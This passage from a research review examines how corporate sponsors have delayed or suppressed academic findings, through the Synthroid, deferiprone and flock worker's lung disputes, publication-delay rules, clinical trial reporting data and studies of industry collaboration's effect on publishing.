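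The fullest account of what followed is Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. Drummond Rennie was a deputy editor there and worked at Dong's university, so he was not neutral, but he quotes letters from both sides. Dong's team gave patients Synthroid and three competing products in random order, each for at least six weeks, without knowing who was taking which. By the end of 1990 the team had found all four equivalent. It later estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save Americans $356 million a year.

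Boots, which had bought Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It objected to the choice of patients, the blood tests and the statistics, and complained to the chancellor and all the vice-chancellors about alleged breaches of research ethics. Its own staff had visited about three times a year to check the work, and it had agreed to the statistical methods in advance. The university investigated twice and found only minor problems. When the university asked for specific ethical allegations to investigate, Boots did not reply.

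JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994, but Dong withdrew it in January 1995, less than two weeks before publication. University lawyers had told her earlier that such clauses had never stopped a paper, but a new lawyer advised her to withdraw it and said the university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. Boots was trying to sell its drug business, which the German company BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion and merged into its subsidiary Knoll. Later in 1995, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her team.

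Rennie thought the university could have asked a judge to decide whether the clause was valid, since it contradicted the university's rules. The plan was dropped because the researchers feared a long court battle and expected no support if they lost.

Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, said he had stopped a flawed study that "would have put millions of patients at risk". A spokeswoman told Sternberg that Boots had also suspected the researchers of leaking information to rivals. The private investigators Boots hired found no evidence of this. The scientific objection had some basis. Average levels of one important hormone were similar on all four products, but individual patients' levels differed, and a thyroid specialist still advised patients not to switch. Other doctors could not weigh that objection until they had the paper.

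The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in April 1996. That November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused Knoll of promoting Synthroid with a misleading study while holding Dong's contrary results. Knoll told the FDA it disagreed, but by then it had agreed not to block Dong's paper. JAMA published the paper in April 1997 with its content unchanged, alongside an apology from Eckert.

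Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) estimated that the delay may have cost American consumers more than $2 billion. In 1999, Knoll settled with a group of states for $42 million, admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to stop claiming that Synthroid was superior (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 1999). It also settled class actions for about $87 million to patients and $46 million to insurers and others who had paid for the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid*. The settlements total about $175 million, less than a tenth of the estimated cost. That estimate optimistically assumes that half of all prescriptions would have switched to cheaper products as soon as the paper came out. But if only a quarter as many had switched, the cost would still have been nearly three times the settlements. Penalties on this scale may not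 deter a company with a product as profitable as Synthroid.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

People with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, need transfusions that gradually cause iron to build up in their organs, and the standard drug for removing it is burdensome to take. In the early 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was studying an alternative called deferiprone, and the Canadian drug company Apotex agreed to sponsor larger trials. The Canadian Association of University Teachers, which represents academics, later commissioned an inquiry into what went wrong. *The Olivieri Report* (2001) sides firmly with Olivieri but prints long extracts from both sides' letters.

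Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract in April 1993 for a trial comparing the two drugs. It barred them from publishing anything without Apotex's written approval during the contract and for a year after it ended. A second contract, signed in October 1995 for a long-term study of patients already taking deferiprone, had no secrecy clause.

It was the long-term study that alarmed Olivieri. By early 1996, only seven of its 19 patients had liver iron in the desirable range. Iron was rising in three and had levelled off above the desirable range in the other nine, three of whom had levels high enough to greatly increase their risk of complications and death. Olivieri concluded that the drug was working in only a minority of patients, while Apotex said about 75 per cent were responding adequately. Both could draw their conclusions from the same data because they seem to have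 disagreed about whether the drug has succeeded when a patient's iron stops rising but remains too high.

The head of the hospital's research ethics board told Olivieri to revise the information given to patients. On 24 May 1996, four days after she sent out the new forms, Apotex ended both trials, recalled the drug and threatened to sue if she disclosed her findings. Michael Spino, who managed the trials for Apotex, wrote that the company "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients" because it considered the information wrong. He also said Apotex could not keep an investigator who did not believe the drug worked. In 1998 the company gave another reason, that Olivieri had violated the trial protocols. The inquiry rejected this as the reason for ending the trials but took no position on whether serious violations had occurred.

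People deciding whether to stay in a trial need to know when the doctor running it sees a risk, even if the sponsor sincerely disagrees, as Apotex may have with Olivieri. Apotex's threat against her was weaker than it looked, because her warning rested on the long-term study, whose contract did not restrict what she could say. According to the inquiry, the lack of a restriction played no role in the dispute as it developed.

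University of Toronto officials accepted that Apotex was acting improperly, and the dean of medicine asked it to stop, but the university took no effective action until 1999. At the time, the university was discussing a donation from Apotex, and by 1998 the two had agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. Olivieri's lawyers came from a doctors' mutual defence organisation, whose main job was to protect her from liability rather than to defend academic freedom.

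She told her patients anyway and presented her findings at a conference in December 1996. In 1997 she reported a second risk, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver. Koren, who was still receiving money from Apotex, published an analysis that found the drug effective and safe, without mentioning the risks or his funding. He also sent anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters and admitted it only after they obtained DNA evidence.

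The hospital removed Olivieri as director of her programme in January 1999. After foreign scientists, the university and two academic staff associations intervened, it restored her authority over research and patient care later that month and promised to help pay her costs if Apotex sued. An earlier review for the hospital had found that she failed to report the second risk properly, but the 2001 inquiry concluded that this review had relied on incorrect testimony. Ontario's medical regulator vindicated her in January 2002, according to CAUT. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) discusses this outcome and the decisions of three independent bodies that considered the case after the 2001 inquiry reported.

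Olivieri's findings reached her patients and other scientists much sooner than Dong's reached doctors. As a result, she faced years of litigation and temporarily lost her post.

### David Kern and the factory visit

The third dispute, involving David Kern of Brown University in Rhode Island, began with a company visit rather than a research contract. Gwynn's *Corporate Collaborations* calls it the best known of three cases described at a meeting on secrecy in science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kern, who directed Brown's occupational medicine programme, had visited a local textile company, Microfibres, with some medical students and signed an agreement not to disclose its trade secrets. More than a year later, the company asked him to investigate lung disease among its workers, and he found several cases of a serious condition that doctors had not recognised before.

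When Kern prepared a short report for a medical conference in 1997, Microfibres argued that the agreement from the earlier visit covered his research and threatened to sue. Officials at his university and hospital urged him to withdraw the report, but he presented it anyway. The hospital closed his programme and declined to renew his contract. Doctors now call the disease flock worker's lung, after the short nylon fibres the factory used.

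A university that checks only its research contracts would miss a non-disclosure agreement signed for a visit.

### What public disputes can and cannot show

These cases show that companies sometimes suppress findings that matter to health, and that the contract explains only part of how they do it. Dong's clause contradicted her university's rules, Olivieri's did not cover the data in question, and Kern's agreement came from a visit. In all three cases, the threat was powerful in large part because the researcher's institution was unwilling to risk a lawsuit.

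Industry money can also weaken organizations that are not bound by a research contract. The American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60 per cent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, debated whether to ask the company to release Dong's paper and narrowly voted against it. One of Dong's co-authors, a distinguished member of the association, did not attend the debate, partly because the research contract barred him from discussing the study.

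These three disputes cannot show how often sponsors delay research or keep it secret. Outsiders hear about a case only if the researcher resists and a journal, newspaper or staff association takes it up. Dong's conflict began in 1990 but did not become public until 1996. Scientists who gave up after the first letter from a company's lawyer would probably not appear in any account.

Public cases are likely to be extreme. David Blumenthal told the Los Angeles Times that none of the scientists in his 1997 survey had reported interference as egregious as in Dong's case. Some had held back undesired results for months, however, and sponsors probably caused some of those delays.

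### Rules on clauses and delays

The universities of Toronto and California had different gaps in their rules. Toronto's policy, in force since 1975, let a sponsor with commercial interests forbid publication for 12 months after a project ended, so Olivieri's contract complied with it. After the dispute became public, the university said its policy would not have allowed such a restriction, but the inquiry found that this was untrue. The University of California prohibited vetoes like Dong's, but it did not generally require a central office to review such contracts until 1993.

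In March 2001, the University of Toronto and its hospitals announced a ban on clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results" (quoted in Kneller et al.). The dean of medicine said the policy would probably have prevented Olivieri's conflict with Apotex. That is doubtful, because Apotex threatened her over data that no clause covered. A ban strengthens researchers' legal position, but they also need an employer who will defend them, and the inquiry recommended both.

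Most rules now allow a short delay for review and patenting, and differ mainly in how long it can last.

| Rule | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| University of California, 1989 guidelines | 30 days for comments, plus 60 for a patent |
| National Institutes of Health, 1994 guidance | 30 to 60 days |
| University of Toronto, as of 2014 | 90 days, and the university can refuse any delay to a thesis |
| University of British Columbia, as of 2014 | Six months |
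| CAUT, 2012 | 60 days |
| American Association of University Professors, 2014 | 30 to 60 days |
| University of Michigan, current opening terms | 30 days for review, plus 60 to 90 for a patent |

The time limits have changed little since 1989. Michigan's terms today are close to the University of California's during Dong's study. The Canadian limits are as of 2014 and may have changed since.

The National Institutes of Health said in 1999 that long publication delays, and sponsors' demands to edit or approve papers, are unacceptable in the research it funds. Since 2023 it has also expected scientists to share a project's data by the time they publish or the grant ends, whichever comes first. The data behind suppressed results should therefore come out even if no paper does, although scientists can justify exceptions. None of these rules applies to a project that a company funds alone.

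The two professors' associations call for stronger protections than the universities do. The Canadian Association of University Teachers' 2012 principles call any interference with a researcher's right to publish unacceptable, whatever the effect on the sponsor, and call for explicit protection of academic freedom in every agreement. The American Association of University Professors says contracts should forbid sponsors to make a researcher revise or delete findings, except to protect genuine trade secrets. Neither association can enforce its principles, which are binding only where a university adopts them or a staff union wins them in bargaining.

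Medical journals have a different kind of power, since drug companies want their successful trials to appear in them. An international committee of medical editors discussed Dong's case in June 1996. In September 2001 the committee declared that its journals would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could withhold publication.

The committee currently recommends that authors avoid agreements, with companies or non-profit bodies, that limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Journals may ask to see the contract in confidence. They can put pressure on a company that hopes to publish, but they have no influence over papers that are never submitted. Laws that require companies to post trial results are meant to fill that gap.

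### Signs that the rules changed behaviour

Written limits have become more common. According to *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a review of conflict-of-interest policies at the 100 universities with the most National Institutes of Health funding in 1998 found that only 12 per cent set a specific limit on publication delays, though some of the others may have had limits in their contract manuals. In 2014, Kneller and colleagues wrote that most American and Canadian research universities had written policies, usually with a limit of less than six months.

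Whether the contracts themselves changed is less clear. Members of the Olivieri inquiry saw recent contracts from other institutions in Canada and the United States that were more restrictive than hers, and that administrators had approved and researchers had signed. In 2012 CAUT complained that most of the Canadian collaboration agreements it had reviewed did not specifically protect academic freedom.

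The best test of the editors' 2001 statement is a comparison of Danish trial protocols from before and after it. The share with some constraint on publication barely changed. Those constraints include the company's right to review a paper, which the editors had not banned, so companies could have given up vetoes without changing the share. But there is no sign of a large change in what companies ask for.

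Judging by their own reports, American life scientists had fewer long delays in publishing undesired results in 2006 than in 1995, if the two surveys asked comparable questions. Stricter university rules and the bad publicity from these disputes may have contributed.

Some companies have got used to the rules. A manager at an American manufacturer told Kneller and colleagues that publication rights had once been the main point of dispute with universities, but that patents had since replaced them. The manager said deals that would have collapsed several years earlier could now take 30 minutes. Most of the North American companies that had clashed with universities over publication said the negotiations had helped them understand why academics need to publish. However, most of these managers were describing successful projects.

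### The case for letting sponsors decide

A professor who led one of the industry projects CAUT had criticised objected to its 2012 principles. He argued that academics who choose to take a company's money should be accountable to the company in some way.

The companies interviewed had more specific complaints. One engineering firm's university projects were usually part of larger jobs for its own clients. A manufacturer worried that students would take what they learned to a competitor, because the university signs the confidentiality agreement and the students do not. Others felt that companies should own the results of research they pay for. In South Korea, university researchers apparently agree with companies that sponsors should be able to remove findings from papers.

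These arguments are strongest for narrow work on a company's own process when the company pays the full cost, which few companies do. Kneller and colleagues reply that a company that wants the results kept secret is asking the university to become a publicly subsidized contract laboratory, and that the case for public funding of academic research would collapse if this became widespread. They accept that some projects may justify secrecy if the sponsor pays the full cost, as the Lambert agreements require, and if researchers know the terms beforehand and can decline without harming their careers.

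Even full payment would not have justified the silence that the companies wanted in the three disputes. Each finding concerned people outside the contract: patients who might have paid less for an equivalent drug, patients taking a drug that might be failing, and workers with damaged lungs. A university can let a sponsor keep a recipe secret and still refuse to let it hide a health risk. This is harder when the recipe itself causes the harm, because fully explaining the risk may require revealing the recipe.

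## Clinical trials followed from registration to results

The three disputes of the 1990s became public because the researchers resisted. To measure how often results go unpublished when nobody objects, investigators need a list of studies compiled regardless of whether they were published. In medicine, ethics committees keep files on the studies they approve, and public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, record what each study plans to do and when it ends.

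Researchers take every study on the list, search journals and registries for its results, and record how long they took to appear. They usually count from the primary completion date, when the last patient provides data for the main outcome. This avoids the main weakness of the surveys, which relied on people to remember and admit what happened. But the method shows only that a result is missing or late, not why. The company may have blocked the paper, the authors may have lost interest, or a journal may have rejected it.

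In studies that follow clinical trials from registration to results, companies often do worse than universities when researchers count journal articles, and much better when they count registry entries.

### Slower to reach journals

Baudart, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Public availability of results of observational studies evaluating an intervention*, followed 489 registered observational studies that ended between late 2007 and 2011. In such studies, researchers watch patients who receive a treatment but don't decide who gets it. Companies had paid for all or part of 334 of the 489 studies. Twelve months after completion, 4.8 per cent of the company-funded studies had appeared in a journal, compared with 15.5 per cent of the others. After 24 months the figures were 13.2 and 38.7 per cent.

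Company-funded studies were larger and mostly about drugs, so Baudart and colleagues adjusted for size, type of treatment and several other differences. The hazard ratio for journal publication was 0.39, so at any given time an unpublished company-funded study was about 40 per cent as likely to be published soon as a comparable study without company funding.

A small British study also found that companies published less often. In *Can UK NHS research ethics committees effectively monitor publication and outcome reporting*, Begum and Kolstoe (2015) traced 116 studies whose end was reported to one ethics committee in 2010 and 2011. Companies had published 3 of their 24 studies, compared with 29 of 80 for universities and the health service (odds ratio 0.25, plausible range 0.07 to 0.92). With one more company paper, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Only about a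 third of the 116 studies were clinical trials, and Begum and Kolstoe did not ask the researchers whether the search had missed any papers.

A gap after one or two years could mean that company results are published late or never. In *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research*, Fung, Yuan and colleagues (2017) compared the speed of publication at different times after 326 trials of new stem cell treatments had ended. At six months, trials without an industry sponsor were being published at four times the rate of industry trials. The ratio fell to 1.93 by one year and to 1 at one year and ten months. By three years it was 0.59, so industry trials were then being published faster. The gap therefore grew for almost two years before it began to close, as one would expect if companies delay papers more often than they withhold them. But only about a quarter of the trials were industry trials,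 so the later ratios are based on few papers.

Trials in cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, show a similar but weaker pattern. Hurley, Prayle and Smyth (2012), in *Delayed publication of clinical trials in cystic fibrosis*, estimated the share of trials that had appeared in a journal by each year after completion. The table leaves out five trials that the US government funded.

| Years after completion | Industry funding (65 trials) | Industry and other funding (22 trials) | Other funding (40 trials) |
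|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 44.9% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 60.2% | 64.4% |

Industry trials were 11 percentage points behind at one year and four points behind at five. Differences this small among so few trials could be due to chance, and Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of funding.

In other groups of trials the gap did not close. Fung and colleagues cite an analysis of 585 large randomised trials, typically five years after they ended, in which 32 per cent of those with industry funding were still unpublished, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. In an Australian and New Zealand registry, 65 per cent of 345 industry-funded trials had led to a paper, compared with 74 per cent of 1,625 others, according to *Publication bias in trials registered in the Australian New Zealand Clinical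 Trials*. The papers that did appear took about the same time in both groups, 4.7 and 4.6 years on average.

Fung and colleagues also describe a company that presented negative trial results as positive in press releases and a conference abstract. The results came from a late-stage trial of Prochymal, a stem cell treatment for a complication of transplants, and nobody published them in full.

### Quicker to reach registries

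Researchers have been able to post summaries of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov since 2008, and the European Union's register also accepts them. Companies post results on both far more often than universities do.

| Studies | Companies: results in registry | Others: results in registry | Companies: journal article | Others: journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU register | 68% | 11% | – | – |
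| Canadian phase IV trials | 55% | 14% | 78% | 66% |
| Swiss trials | 54% | 3% | 50% | 49% |
| Saudi studies | 48% | 4% | – | – |

*Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* (Sándor-Bajusz, Kraut and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study for the European figures of 68.1 per cent for industry trials and 11.0 per cent for others. Its own Hungarian sample gave almost the same result, 73 and 11 per cent, but included only nine non-industry trials, so the 11 per cent represents a single trial.

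The Canadian figures come from *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site* (Lexchin, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a study of trials of drugs already on the market. Companies posted results sooner, after a median of 1.21 years compared with 1.85 for other trials, but their journal articles came later, after 2.0 years compared with 1.5. The paper gives the share of industry-funded trials with an article as 82 per cent, but its counts (339 of 433) give 78. It also reports that the difference from other trials was not significant, but a standard test on the same counts shows that it was highly significant.

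The clearest comparison is Swiss. Klatte, Sluka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, started from the files of one ethics committee and looked for the results of 103 trials that had ended by August 2020. Companies had published journal articles for 13 of their 26 trials, and academic investigators for 38 of their 77, practically the same share. But companies had posted registry results for 14 trials and academics for two. Counting either kind, results were available for 69 per cent of company trials and 52 per cent of academic ones. (Klatte and colleagues print 45 per cent for the academics, which does not match their own count of 40 trials.)

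Baudart's observational studies show the same reversal. When the researchers added results on ClinicalTrials.gov and on company websites to the journal articles, 30.8 per cent of company-funded studies had public results at 12 months, compared with 18.7 per cent of the others. With other differences held constant, the hazard ratio rose from 0.39 to 1.16, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. All the results on company websites came from three firms, Bayer, GSK and Novo Nordisk.

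A registry entry presents results in tables, without an argument or review by a journal's referees, so it is quick to produce. It isn't necessarily less complete than a journal article. Baudart and colleagues looked at studies whose main outcome was safety and checked whether each source gave the number of harmful events in each group of patients. Journal articles did so for 86 per cent of the studies, registry entries for 91 per cent and company websites for 80 per cent.

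Universities and funders, though, judge scientists by their published papers, and Sándor-Bajusz and colleagues point out that registry results add nothing to a researcher's record. A company can therefore make its findings public in a registry while the doctors who ran the study wait for credit.

### What the law requires

Much of the gap in registry entries exists because the law exempts some trials from reporting results. Phase I trials of a new drug test safety and dose in a small group, phases II and III test whether the drug works, and phase IV follows approval. Since 2007, section 801 of the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act has required the results of many trials to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the requirement covers certain trials of drugs, biological products and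 medical devices that the FDA regulates. It excludes phase I trials, observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and small feasibility tests of devices. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017.

The trial's sponsor must register the trial and report its results. Under this law, the sponsor is the organisation that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it, whoever pays. A university sponsor can pass the duty to the professor in charge. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of primary completion.

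European Union guidance from 2012 also sets a 12-month limit, but only for trials of medicines, and it exempts most phase I trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that medicines account for a small minority of university trials. Most test things such as surgery, exercise programmes and diagnostic methods, which the guidance does not cover.

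A set of diabetes drug trials shows how much the legal duty to post results matters. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that 110 of the 124 trials covered by US law (89 per cent) had posted results. Of the 687 other trials that had reached primary completion, 177 (26 per cent) had done so. Some of that gap could still come from the companies' other habits, because the law does not cover a random selection of trials.

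### How many comply

The newest count for the United States comes from the FDA, which sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). The reminders concerned more than 3,000 trials that were "highly likely" to fall under the law, according to The National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* gives the share of trials with missing results as 29.6 per cent, so the FDA must have examined about 10,000.

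Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that "companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA reminds more than 2200 sponsors and researchers to disclose trial results*. The count of 2200 does not establish this, because it includes universities as well as companies, and the missing results may be favourable or the paperwork may be unfinished.

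Earlier counts used different measures, and those that included only results posted within a year were much lower.

- In March 2024, 77 per cent of the trials with a legal duty on ClinicalTrials.gov had met it, according to Lucassen, Bergmann and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*. The European register had reached 81 per cent in 2022. These figures probably include results that arrived late.
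- A 2020 analysis that Klatte and colleagues cite found that 41 per cent of covered US trials had posted results within a year.
- An older study that Fung and colleagues cite put the share within a year at 22 per cent.

The FDA's 2026 figure of about 70 per cent may not be comparable with the earlier 77 per cent, because the agency chose the trials by its own method. The share of trials with results posted within a year almost doubled between the two older studies. Cohorts of trials that ended before 2018, when the US rules began to have an effect, therefore come from a period when companies had much less reason to post unwelcome results.

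Enforcement has been mild. The FDA can fine a sponsor $14,724 a day for each study, but by 2025 it had not fined anyone, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). The agency sends letters instead, most recently to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

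In Europe, the share of trials with reported results varies widely between national regulators. Among trials that took place in a single EU country, *Trends and variation in data quality and availability* found results for 54 per cent of those under the British regulator, 7.5 per cent in the Netherlands and 4.7 per cent in Norway. The gap more likely reflects how much attention regulators and universities give to reporting than a difference that large in how secretive researchers are.

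### Staff, trial types and missing papers

Posting results takes time, and large companies employ people to do it. Keyes and colleagues surveyed American universities and teaching hospitals that had answered the same questions about six years earlier. In the first survey, the median institution had 0.08 of a full-time position for registration and results, or about three hours a week. By 2023 the median was half a position, and the share of institutions with a written policy on posting results had risen from 35 to 68 per cent. Academic institutions still post results less reliably than companies.

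The Swiss trials also suggest that support helps academic teams register their trials. Academic teams that used the hospital's trials unit registered 103 of their 104 trials, while other academic teams registered 203 of 238. But teams that ask for help may already be more careful.

Universities and companies also run different kinds of study, which exaggerates the reporting gap in some comparisons. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* (Aldurdunji, 2026) found that companies had posted results for 119 of their 247 completed studies, while universities, hospitals and other non-industry bodies had posted them for 26 of 686 (4 per cent). But 72 per cent of the non-industry studies had no drug phase, because they tested devices, procedures or behaviour, or only observed patients. US reporting law does not cover many studies of this sort, so the 4 per cent reflects the mix of studies more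 than compliance.

Errors in the searches can also favour companies. An automatic search of journal articles for a trial's registration number will miss papers that omit it. In the Swiss sample, 11 of the 13 company papers gave the number, compared with 18 of the 38 academic ones. Lexchin and colleagues, who searched by hand, found 48 articles that ClinicalTrials.gov had linked to the wrong trial.

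Other errors favour universities. Most of these cohorts include only completed studies, and *Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials* reports that commercial trials in children are more likely to be completed than academic ones. These cohorts leave out academic trials that stop because they run out of money or patients, so the missing results don't count against the university. Missing results from unregistered trials don't count either, and the Swiss sample had 36 unregistered academic trials and five unregistered company trials.

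### Why cancer specialists say results go missing

Investigators can explain why a trial went unpublished, which counts of missing papers don't show. Lucassen and colleagues interviewed 21 investigators, nearly all of them cancer doctors, in 2023. All worked on early trials, in which a new drug is tested for the first time. Most of these trials don't have to post results. Only 49 to 72 per cent of phase I trials lead to a journal article, according to research cited in the study.

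The investigators rarely described a company forbidding them to publish. More often, they said, the company dropped the drug, lost interest and moved the staff to another project, so nobody was left to check the data or comment on a draft. One said most companies "have a new focus" and were not trying to keep the results from the public. Large trials, with 30 or 40 hospitals taking part, made this worse because no single doctor felt that the trial was theirs, and some who had treated only a few of the patients felt less obliged to publish.

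The contracts usually promised publication. One investigator said these commitments were "never, ever upheld", and that doctors could not take a company to court over them. Contracts with no guarantee of publication were a concern in the earlier surveys of medical schools, but a guarantee has little effect if nobody has the time or money to enforce it.

Academics had their own reasons for not publishing. They put patients ahead of writing papers, junior researchers left when their contracts ended, and journals preferred trials of drugs that worked. One investigator said of the less successful drugs that "nobody cares and nobody is really determined to spend time".

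This sort of neglect can do as much damage as deliberate suppression. The obstacles came up mainly when a drug had failed, so most of the missing results are unfavorable. Another company may later test a similar compound on new patients without knowing that the first one failed.

The interviews are likely to overstate the problem. Three senior researchers chose whom to invite, mostly from people they had worked with, and the invitation said that results were increasingly going unshared. No one from a company took part. Doctors may also not know whether a company that cites a lack of resources actually wants to keep a failure quiet. But these doctors could have accused companies of hiding failures and mostly described indifference instead, which makes their account more believable.

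### Company-run trials and academic trials with company money

The Swiss, British, Saudi and EU figures separate trials that companies designed and ran, with hospital doctors recruiting the patients, from trials that universities or hospitals ran. The comparison shows how well companies report their own research. Most of these cohorts were not designed to show how company funding affects academic research.

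An academic trial that a company helps to pay for usually falls in the academic group. *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials*, a Danish study, counted a trial as academic, whoever paid for it, if a public employee seemed to control the data and the right to publish, and no company's name was on the front page of the protocol. If company money slowed the trials it helped fund, the delay would make the academic group look worse compared with the companies.

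Baudart, Lexchin and the Australian researchers grouped studies by funding instead. This is closer to the question, but it combines companies' own trials with academic trials that received some company money. In the Canadian sample, 336 of the 480 industry-funded trials had no other funder, so the results mostly describe companies' own trials.

Company-run trials are still relevant to academic research because the doctors who recruit the patients are often academics whom the company does not employ. The company usually holds the full data, and most protocols give it a right to review or block the paper. If the company posts the results in a registry after one year but the journal article takes two, these doctors still face a publication delay, though the registry entry may be enough for other scientists and patients.

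Only the cystic fibrosis study reports separately on trials with both industry and other funding, and companies may have run some of these. For the first three years, the mixed-funding trials were published at almost the same pace as industry trials. After five years, about 60 per cent had appeared in a journal, close to the share for every other large group. With only 22 such trials, the study would probably have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. A useful test would compare academic trials with and without company money, searching both journals and registries for results. Ethics committees already hold the protocols, which usually list the funders.

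## Effects on the number of papers and on later research

In medicine, investigators can use a registry to find studies that never led to a paper. Most other fields have no such list, so economists have counted the papers that scientists do publish and asked whether company involvement raises or lowers the number. These counts alone provide little evidence about secrecy. A few natural experiments, in which an outside event changed who could use a finding, provide better evidence of how much restrictions hinder other scientists.

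### More papers, up to a point

A company partner can bring money, equipment and new research problems, but it can also take up a scientist's time and restrict what she publishes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015) expected the benefits to be larger at first and the drawbacks to outweigh them later. They tested this using data on 3,991 engineers at 40 British universities between 1986 and 2007.

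They measured collaboration through grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of British engineering research. The council encourages applicants to find company partners, who usually contribute cash or services, but does not require it. For each engineer, the researchers calculated what share of the council's money over five years had come through grants with a company partner. They then related this share, s, to the number of papers the engineer published in the following year. For a junior lecturer with a grant and no patents, their main estimate is:

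ln(1 + papers) = 0.471 + 0.199 + 0.925L − 1.710L², where L = ln(1 + s)

The 0.471 is the starting point for a lecturer without a grant, and having one adds 0.199. The last two terms make output rise and then fall as the share increases.

| Share of grant money with company partners | Papers a year |
|---|---|
| No grant at all | 0.60 |
| 0% | 0.95 |
| 31% | 1.21 |
| 50% | 1.15 |
| 72% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.63 |

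A lecturer publishes the most papers when 31 per cent of her grants include a company, about a quarter more than a lecturer with no company partners. Above 72 per cent, she publishes fewer than if none of her grants included a company. If all of them do, she publishes hardly more than a lecturer with no grant.

The turning point is measured as a share of public grant money, although later writers often describe it as 30 to 40 per cent of a researcher's projects. The measure leaves out research that companies paid for directly, so the engineers at the peak probably had a larger share of company work than 31 per cent. The peak moves to 17 per cent when the calculation uses two years of grants instead of five.

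Banal-Estañol and colleagues compared each engineer with herself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent. They also tried to allow for engineers who become better at attracting good partners. To do this, they predicted collaboration from the number of manufacturers near the university and the department's share of company funding, which made the estimated rise and fall in papers steeper. The method assumes that a department's company ties affect an engineer's papers only through her own collaboration, but a department that depends on company contracts may also leave its staff less time to write.

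The decline at high shares is weak evidence of secrecy, because the data cannot separate the five possible reasons that Banal-Estañol and colleagues give for it. Only one is that companies delay or suppress papers. The others are that the extra ideas get worse, that researchers have too many ideas to develop properly, that coordination takes time, and that companies' problems are often far from the research frontier.

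European inventors have to file for a patent before they publish, so patenting could delay papers. Banal-Estañol and colleagues found that engineers who filed a patent published more in basic science journals that same year, but the increase in applied journals came later. They think this may be a sign of secrecy in applied research. Across all journals together, they found no sign of delay.

### Other counts

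Studies that test for a linear relationship between industry involvement and publication have reached conflicting results. Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2011), in *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity*, found that German science and engineering professors with a larger share of industry funding later published fewer and less influential papers, but their patents were cited more. Banal-Estañol and colleagues point out that results would conflict in this way if light involvement helps and heavy involvement hurts. Most studies of academic patenting, which takes little contact with a company, find that it is associated with publishing more papers. American academics who received grants to start or join companies published less afterwards.

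Public funders can also reduce how much researchers publish. Banal-Estañol and colleagues cite a study of 221 university researchers funded by NASA, in which those who received repeated funding published less. Any funder with its own practical aims may draw researchers away from publishable work, whether or not it wants secrecy.

The projects that companies join also differ from those they avoid, which makes comparison difficult. Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2017), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, dealt with this by studying simultaneous discoveries, in which separate teams found nearly the same thing at about the same time. They compared academics on these teams who had company collaborators with those who did not. The academics with company collaborators later published more papers on the topic and filed fewer patents. Having partners who handled the commercial side may have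 let them concentrate on science. This fits the survey by Hong and Walsh, in which collaborating with companies was associated with less secrecy and company funding with more.

### When national budgets ran out

Czarnitzki and colleagues wanted a study that assigned company sponsorship at random, and a European programme called Eurostars came close to this by accident. It funds research projects that small companies lead and that universities and research institutes can join. Experts scored every application on a common scale, but each country paid only for its own participants. If one partner's country had spent its budget, the whole project got nothing, whatever its score. A project with, say, a Belgian partner could therefore be refused while a lower-scoring one with a Danish partner was funded.

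Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens (2026), in *The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production*, used shortages in countries' funding to compare scientists who got funding with those who did not. They studied 682 scientists who applied between 2008 and 2013, 51 per cent of whom were funded, and kept to the range of scores in which some projects were funded and others of similar quality were not. Applicants could hardly have planned around the shortages, because the programme did not publish how much money each country had relative to demand. The two groups had similar publication records before applying.

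| Papers a year after funding | Change compared with unfunded applicants |
|---|---|
| All papers | +3% (could be chance) |
| Papers with a company co-author | +25% |
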